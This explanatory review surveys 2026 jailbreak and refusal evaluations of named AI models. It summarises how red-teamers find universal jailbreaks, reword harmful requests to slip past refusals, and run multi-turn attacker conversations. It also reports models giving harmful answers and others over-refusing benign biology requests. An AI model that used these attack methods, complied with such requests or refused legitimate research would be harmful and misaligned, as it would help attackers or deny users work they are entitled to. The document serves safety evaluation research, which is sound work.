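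However, a combined rate for models from two companies can't be used to test either company's claims. The list also includes no Gemini model and no older versions of the models on it. The comparison was meant to show how far DeepSeek was behind, so the American models only had to be a reasonable standard.

CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American reference models, and they allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. It seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI cautions that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards even if it resists jailbreaks well.

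### The price of a jailbreak for four named models

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how four leading models were tested under identical conditions with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI automatically generated a wide range of attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

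| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI describes the spread as more than a hundredfold. That is true for Grok, since $14,000 is about 240 times $58, but for Gemini the published figures guarantee only a ratio of about 47. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, so the low cost of breaking them doesn't depend on one lucky discovery.

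Measuring effort in money has some advantages over measuring it in expert hours. Anyone can compare the amount with what a criminal group might afford. An automated test also treats every model the same way, whereas a human expert may be more familiar with one company's defences. Naming the models lets readers hold each company responsible for its result.

The ranking agrees with earlier results from HELM's version of HarmBench, FORTRESS and FAR.AI's own persuasion test, where Gemini models also did much worse than their GPT and Claude rivals. These tests covered different Gemini versions and very different requests, so a flaw in one benchmark is unlikely to explain all the results.

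FAR.AI argues that the weakest model matters most because attackers can choose among models. With the leaderboard, it published a minimal standard made up of defences that other companies already use. It says every weakness it found has a known remedy.

### What a cost floor shows

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, and it depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. The general logic of such bounds is simple, though FAR.AI's own calculation may differ. If $N$ independent attacks all fail, then with 95% confidence the share $p$ of such attacks that would work is below about $3/N$. If each attempt costs $c$, the expected cost of finding one that works is

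$$\frac{c}{p}\gtrsim\frac{cN}{3}$$

Tripling the number of failed attacks would therefore triple the cost floor without any change in the model. The true cost for Claude Fable 5 could be $15,000 or $15 million. The top of the leaderboard is already saturated, in the sense that the floor can't rank Claude against GPT or show whether successors that pass the same test have improved.

The lower bound applies only to attacks of the kind FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, and its headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. AISI's result for GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work, which would cost less than the $14,000 bound at any rate below about $2,300 an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and may be better defended, but the comparison is a reason not to treat the bound as what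 a skilled attacker would pay.

A jailbreak can also be dangerous without meeting FAR.AI's definition of universal. One that worked on 70% of the biology requests would not qualify, but a malicious user may need only one answer. However, a real attacker might face higher costs if, for example, a company closes accounts that send thousands of suspicious prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices. Once somebody shares a working jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing until the company blocks it.

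The requests cover only weapons and cyberattacks, where companies have invested most. AISI's results suggest that the same models could be much easier to break for fraud or harassment, so the leaderboard shouldn't replace benchmarks that cover more topics.

FAR.AI notes that companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows improvement but not whether the model is secure. Its own leaderboard has the opposite limitation, because the July 2026 results include only one model from each company. The results support Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims of strong safeguards, but they can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than Claude Opus 4.8. FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them. Running the same attacks on a few older models would show roughly how the cost of breaking safeguards has changed between versions, at least for models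 weak enough for that cost to be estimated.

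## Borderline, disguised and multi-turn requests in 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor on all its safety evaluations. Anthropic's June 2026 figures for Claude Sonnet 5 are more mixed. Anthropic tested its models with single requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, and with safe requests on the same subjects. It ran the tests through the API without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt from claude.ai, where the Mythos models aren't available.

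| Model | Harmful responses, API | Harmful responses, claude.ai | Safe requests refused, API | Safe requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 1.71% | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.14% | – | 0.01% | – |
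| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | – | 0.03% | – |

From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, the rate of harmful responses rose by almost half on the API and fell by more than half on claude.ai. Both changes are several times larger than the published margins of error. Anthropic traces the rise mainly to questions about illegal drugs, where Sonnet 5's harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. The system prompt on claude.ai largely prevented this, but Sonnet 5 also refused more safe requests there than Sonnet 4.6 did.

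Mythos Preview's harmful response rate is 4.14% here, but an unofficial summary of the model's own card gave 2.16%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. This difference is nearly twice the gap between the two Sonnet models on the API, so revising the test changed the score more than switching models did, as also happened with Opus 4 in 2025.

Anthropic also runs longer conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user. On child safety, Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately throughout 96% of conversations with the claude.ai system prompt, compared with 85% for Sonnet 4.6. Without the prompt, the rates were 88% for Sonnet 5 and 92% for Sonnet 4.6, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Sonnet 5 tended to ask early what a cybersecurity request was for, whereas Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until a clearly harmful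 step appeared.

Most of the requests used to produce these figures are plainly harmful or plainly safe, but several outside studies from 2026 use requests that are harder to classify.

### How RefusalBench works

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested how 19 models handle requests from biology research. They work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and wanted to know which models scientists can rely on for legitimate protein design. Their benchmark has 47 sets of three requests. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the protein changes, which determines the tier:

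- A benign request concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- A borderline request concerns a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- A dual-use request concerns a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires the highest level of containment or appears on the US government's list of dangerous agents.

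In one set, the task is to design a new protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human growth-factor receptor in the benign tier, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline tier and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use tier. Because the task is the same, a difference in refusals between tiers should reflect the target's risk, not the type of work.

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent each request to each model five times, with a short system prompt that described the model as a helpful research assistant. A panel of models from other developers sorted the answers into full help, partial help, deflection, direct refusal and answers with no usable content. The refusal rates below combine deflections and direct refusals.

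### Youden's J

A refusal rate on its own doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, a measure that originally comes from medical testing. If $R_h$ is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and $R_b$ is the share of benign prompts that it refuses, then

$$J = R_h + (1-R_b) - 1 = R_h - R_b$$

A perfect model has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything, answers everything or refuses at random has an expected J of 0.

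Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Model A refuses 95 of the harmful prompts and 90 of the benign ones, so its J is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Model B refuses 80 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the benign ones, so its J is 0.75. Model A refuses more than twice as many prompts overall but barely distinguishes between the two kinds. Model B distinguishes between them far better, although it helps with four times as many harmful prompts. Like Stanford AIMS Lab's score for OR-Bench, J gives equal weight to helping with harmful prompts and refusing benign ones.

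The main J in RefusalBench counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, which is debatable. A protein that binds to a toxin could lead to a treatment, and Weidener and colleagues say that dual-use requests keep a legitimate research context. They also wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, with an explicit harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose, and kept the wording private. The last column below uses refusals of these 15 instead of refusals of dual-use requests.

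| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
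| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 45.3% | 0.030 | 0.453 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks poor on the first measure but excellent on the second. It refused nearly all the clearly harmful requests and few of the others, as one would expect if Google wanted the model to help with legitimate research on dangerous organisms. GPT-5.5 refused slightly more benign requests than borderline ones, which caution about risk doesn't easily explain.

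Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the highest dual-use J (0.787) but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of all requests, more than any other model, but had a J of 0.038.

### Claude Opus 4.7 refused more and discriminated less

RefusalBench gives only a current ranking for GPT and Gemini, because the two GPT models differ in size as well as version and the two Gemini models are both version 3.1. The three Opus models are successive versions. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but J fell by 65% with Opus 4.7.

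Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 usually answered, and the reverse never happened. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 23 going the same way would be $2\times(1/2)^{23}$, or about one in four million. Of the 23, 21 were benign and two were borderline.

The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7. Nearly all of the increase came from requests about ordinary human proteins, so it mostly does not reflect a gain in safety. Opus 4.7 could not improve on dual-use requests because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

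Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression in calibration rather than a safety improvement, which is clearly right for the requests they tested. However, they didn't use jailbreaks in the benchmark, so the stricter refusals could have made Opus 4.7 harder to attack without affecting its score. They acknowledge that their data show no such benefit, but this doesn't rule one out.

### A model's refusal or a filter's

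Some of Claude's refusals may come from a content filter rather than the model. The three-judge panel attributed 99.8% of refusals by Claude models to safety policy. On the 15 clearly harmful requests, every Claude refusal was a content-filter block. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret their results as describing Anthropic's access path (everything between the user's request and the answer) rather than the model's weights.

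A further experiment, which tested four other system prompts on 36 of the requests with five models, supports this reading. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 27 to 87 points. A separate filter would be less sensitive to the system prompt than a model that receives it as an instruction.

Claude's refusals also depended heavily on the type of task. Even when the target was a benign human protein, the Claude models refused 84% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10% of requests to predict a structure. A filter trained to recognise protein engineering could produce that pattern, but one that only looked for the names of dangerous organisms wouldn't.

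This distinction helps explain a large gap between Anthropic's figures and RefusalBench's. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40% of safe requests in Anthropic's API test and 32.3% of benign ones in RefusalBench. The prompts differ, as few ordinary users make requests like RefusalBench's, such as asking for a new enzyme. But Anthropic says its results for Sonnet 5 leave out the safeguards it uses in production, and presumably the same is true of the older models in that test. Those safeguards include real-time classifiers for biological risks, which a scientist would encounter.

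The fall in J between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could likewise come from a stricter filter, a change in training, or both. To find out which, Anthropic would have to run the same requests with the filter off.

### Partial help

Many answers in RefusalBench give partial help, so they don't fit a two-way split between refusal and compliance. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and gave partial help on at least 10% of them. (The count excludes Llama 3.3, the open-model control.) Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help most often, on 64.3% of these requests, and full help on another 16.2%. Its compliance rate is therefore 16% if only full help counts and 81% if partial help counts too. For GPT-5.5, the rates are 5% and 12%.

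Weidener and colleagues describe the typical partial answer as real procedural guidance combined with caveats. Only about a third of these nine models' partial answers included a safety-related reason for withholding something. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as missing information. A subject expert would need to read the answers to judge how useful they would be to a malicious user.

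### Do fewer harmful answers require more refusals?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models. OR-Bench, by contrast, showed a strong trade-off between refusing toxic prompts and answering safe ones, and Opus 4.7 might also be taken as evidence that models can only become safer by refusing more. Al Hasan and Biswas tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their results can't confirm or contradict claims by those models' developers.

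Al Hasan and Biswas collected more than seven million answers, but the precision of a correlation across models depends on the number of models. With 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which rules out a trade-off as strong as the one in OR-Bench but not a moderate one. The results are also hard to compare directly, because OR-Bench's original rule counts a harmless reply to a toxic prompt as compliance, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas count only unsafe replies.

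A model can have low rates of both errors. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of OR-Bench's safe prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of its toxic ones. Airavata, a small Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

Al Hasan and Biswas also compared versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. As with Opus, over-refusal rose in Llama when harmful compliance was already near zero. It went from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Across the Qwen versions, over-refusal stayed low and harmful compliance fell slightly.

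They conclude that refusal behaviour is more stable within a model family than between families, probably because each company keeps its training goals similar across versions. The evidence is thin because the differences between the two families weren't statistically significant. The pattern also doesn't hold for every company. In OR-Bench, for example, GPT-3.5's over-refusal fell sharply between snapshots.

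The two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance, so a small change in harmful compliance between versions could depend on the choice of judge.

### Images and human raters, from GPT-4o to GPT-5

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) did not use automated judges in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They work at Appen, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. Their 26 red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts contain only text, and the other half are equivalents that include an image.

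The researchers sent these prompts to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later to their successors, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who did not know which model had answered then rated each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The study has more than 82,000 ratings. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that led to any harmful content.

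This design compares versions directly, but the published results contradict each other. The table compares the attack success rates with the overall percentage-point changes that Ford and colleagues report.

| Versions | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts | Reported overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 6.7% → 27.4% | 4.3% → 26.2% | +8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 | under 3% → about 19–20% | under 3% → about 19–20% | +10 points |

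The rates imply a rise of about 21 points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude. For GPT on text-only prompts, even the direction of the change is unclear, because Ford and colleagues report a fall of 4 points but the rates show a rise of 22.

For the first phase, the paper reports an average attack success rate across all four older models of 35% on text prompts and 31% on prompts with images, or 33% overall. Subtracting the reported changes from the second-phase rates gives an average of 32% for these models, close to the reported 33%, whereas their separate rates average less than 28%. The smaller rises of 8 and 10 points are therefore more likely to be right, though only a correction to the paper could settle it.

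Even these smaller rises are probably not due to chance. If each pair of text and image prompts counts as a single request, the rise is about 2.6 standard errors for GPT and 3.9 for Claude. The rater panel shrank from 17 people to 12 in the second phase, and the smaller panel may have been stricter. But stricter rating can't easily explain the rises for GPT and Claude, because the reported rates for the other two model families, Pixtral and Qwen, fell over the same period.

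A more likely explanation is that the newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often. Raters can find more to object to in an answer than in a refusal. GPT-5's safe completions, for example, may sometimes have gone slightly too far. The attack success rate seems to count mildly and extremely harmful answers the same, so it can rise even if the worst answers become rarer. Claude's answers still had the lowest expected harm of the four families in both phases, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its high refusal rate.

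Claude's safety score on HELM's version of HarmBench also fell from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, so two quite different tests suggest that the newer model was more compliant. The results conflict for GPT, since GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4o on HarmBench. GPT-5 may be better than GPT-4o at refusing blunt requests but give more borderline answers to the adversarial prompts that Appen's red teamers wrote.

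### The same requests in different words

Rewording a request can affect compliance far more than changing the model version. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword explicit harmful requests from an existing benchmark without changing their aim. Across 31 models from 11 companies, the explicit requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the reworded ones about 55%. Each reworded request was a single message and was not tailored to a particular model.

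Reworded requests succeeded least often with Anthropic's models, at 16.7%, 14 points higher than the rate for explicit requests. OpenAI's rate for reworded requests was about 42%, and several companies' rates exceeded 65%. These averages pool each company's models, so they show how companies currently rank but not whether new versions improved on old ones.

A comparison based on explicit requests appears to reveal little. Halving the average model's compliance with explicit requests would lower that rate by about two points, while the gap between explicit and reworded requests is 51 points. Developers' statements about explicit requests could therefore all be correct without covering most of the problem.

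Galisai and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that models recognise familiar wording more than harmful intent. This is plausible, particularly since the original requests resemble those in many public benchmarks. But some of the rewritten requests may be vaguer or less harmful than the originals, which would make answering them less of a failure. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and people reviewed only the uncertain cases. The 55% figure would be more convincing if people checked more of the rewritten requests and answers.

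The success rate was similar for weapons (57%), cyberattacks (56%) and manipulation (55%). The UK AI Security Institute had found much stronger defenses against biological misuse than against other kinds, but mainly in leading products with extra filters. An average over 11 companies includes many models without such filters.

### Long conversations with APIs and consumer apps

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), of McGill University in Canada, tested how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI respond when a user persists with harmful requests. The tests covered six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill, including incitement to violence and encouraging children to harm themselves. The researchers are independent of the companies, but they use the results to argue for the legislation.

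An open-source model played a determined user, pursuing one of ten harmful goals in English or French for up to 20 turns. A second model judged whether each reply was a refusal and, if not, scored how convincing and specific it was. An attack counted as successful only if a reply scored at least 4 out of 5 for both convincingness and specificity, a stricter standard than in Appen's study.

Of 420 conversations, 145 (35%) ended with the harmful content in full. There were 60 conversations for each product and means of access:

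| Product | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | – | 5% |

Chance could easily explain the differences between the API and the app for Gemini and Claude. For Claude, the difference was one success against four. ChatGPT's app did better than its API by about 2.6 standard errors, but that figure overstates the certainty because the 60 conversations repeat the same ten goals.

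The app's safeguards may not explain the difference between the app and API results. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, but the app mostly used a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the more capable GPT-5.5. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of extra filters with that of a different model. API results for a named GPT version also may not apply to the model that a ChatGPT user gets, even before any filters apply.

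Claude's 2% API result is similarly limited because it comes from Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and can't be applied to Opus or Sonnet. Steel and colleagues reached all the APIs through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which could have affected the results.

Meta AI's good result came largely from a filter that blocked 87% of its conversations, often at a harmless opening message. The audit included no set of safe requests, so it can't show how often the same filter would block an ordinary user. Steel and colleagues deliberately left out over-refusal, arguing that companies already have a commercial reason to fix it. RefusalBench's results for Opus 4.7 suggest that this incentive doesn't always work quickly.

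The 35% also combines harms of very different severity. For intimate images made without consent, the attacker asked only for help finding tools, whereas a person could act directly on some of the self-harm content. Three of the 49 self-harm conversations in which a product suggested a crisis line still ended with the harmful content.

### One version change in the Canadian audit

The audit mostly ranks current models, but Google released a new one while it was under way, so Steel and colleagues repeated all the API tests to compare Gemini 3 Flash Preview with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The overall success rate rose from 58% to 62%, a difference of two conversations out of 60.

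That flat result may combine larger changes in opposite directions. Successful attacks on self-harm topics fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and the newer model suggested a crisis resource in nine of those conversations, up from two. Successful attacks on bullying of children rose from one of six to all six. In exact tests, the probability of a change at least this large occurring by chance was about 4% for self-harm and 1.5% for bullying. That isn't strong evidence when there are six categories to compare, and the bullying result comes from a single goal, tried three times in each language.

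The success rate also changed differently by language, rising from 57% to 77% in English but falling from 60% to 47% in French. A tester who used only English would probably have concluded that Gemini had become less safe, while one who used only French might have reported an improvement.

The same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. When Steel and colleagues repeated a test with the same product, language and goal, the outcome differed between attempts in 27% of cases. The share was 50% for Gemini and 5% for Claude's API. A single test result is therefore weak evidence about a model that complies about half the time.

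Repeated testing can reduce this problem, and it doesn't require a large institution. *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI* (Naik, 2026) describes a tracker that one person built to test six Claude, GPT and Gemini models every week. Each week it draws a new sample of 400 attack prompts and 100 safe ones from a fixed pool of 29,362. If a model complied with 10% of the attacks, its rate would have to change by about four percentage points between two weeks to be distinguishable from chance. The tracker mostly covers older models and includes no direct successor to any of them, so it is better suited to detecting changes in a model whose name stays the same than to comparing versions.
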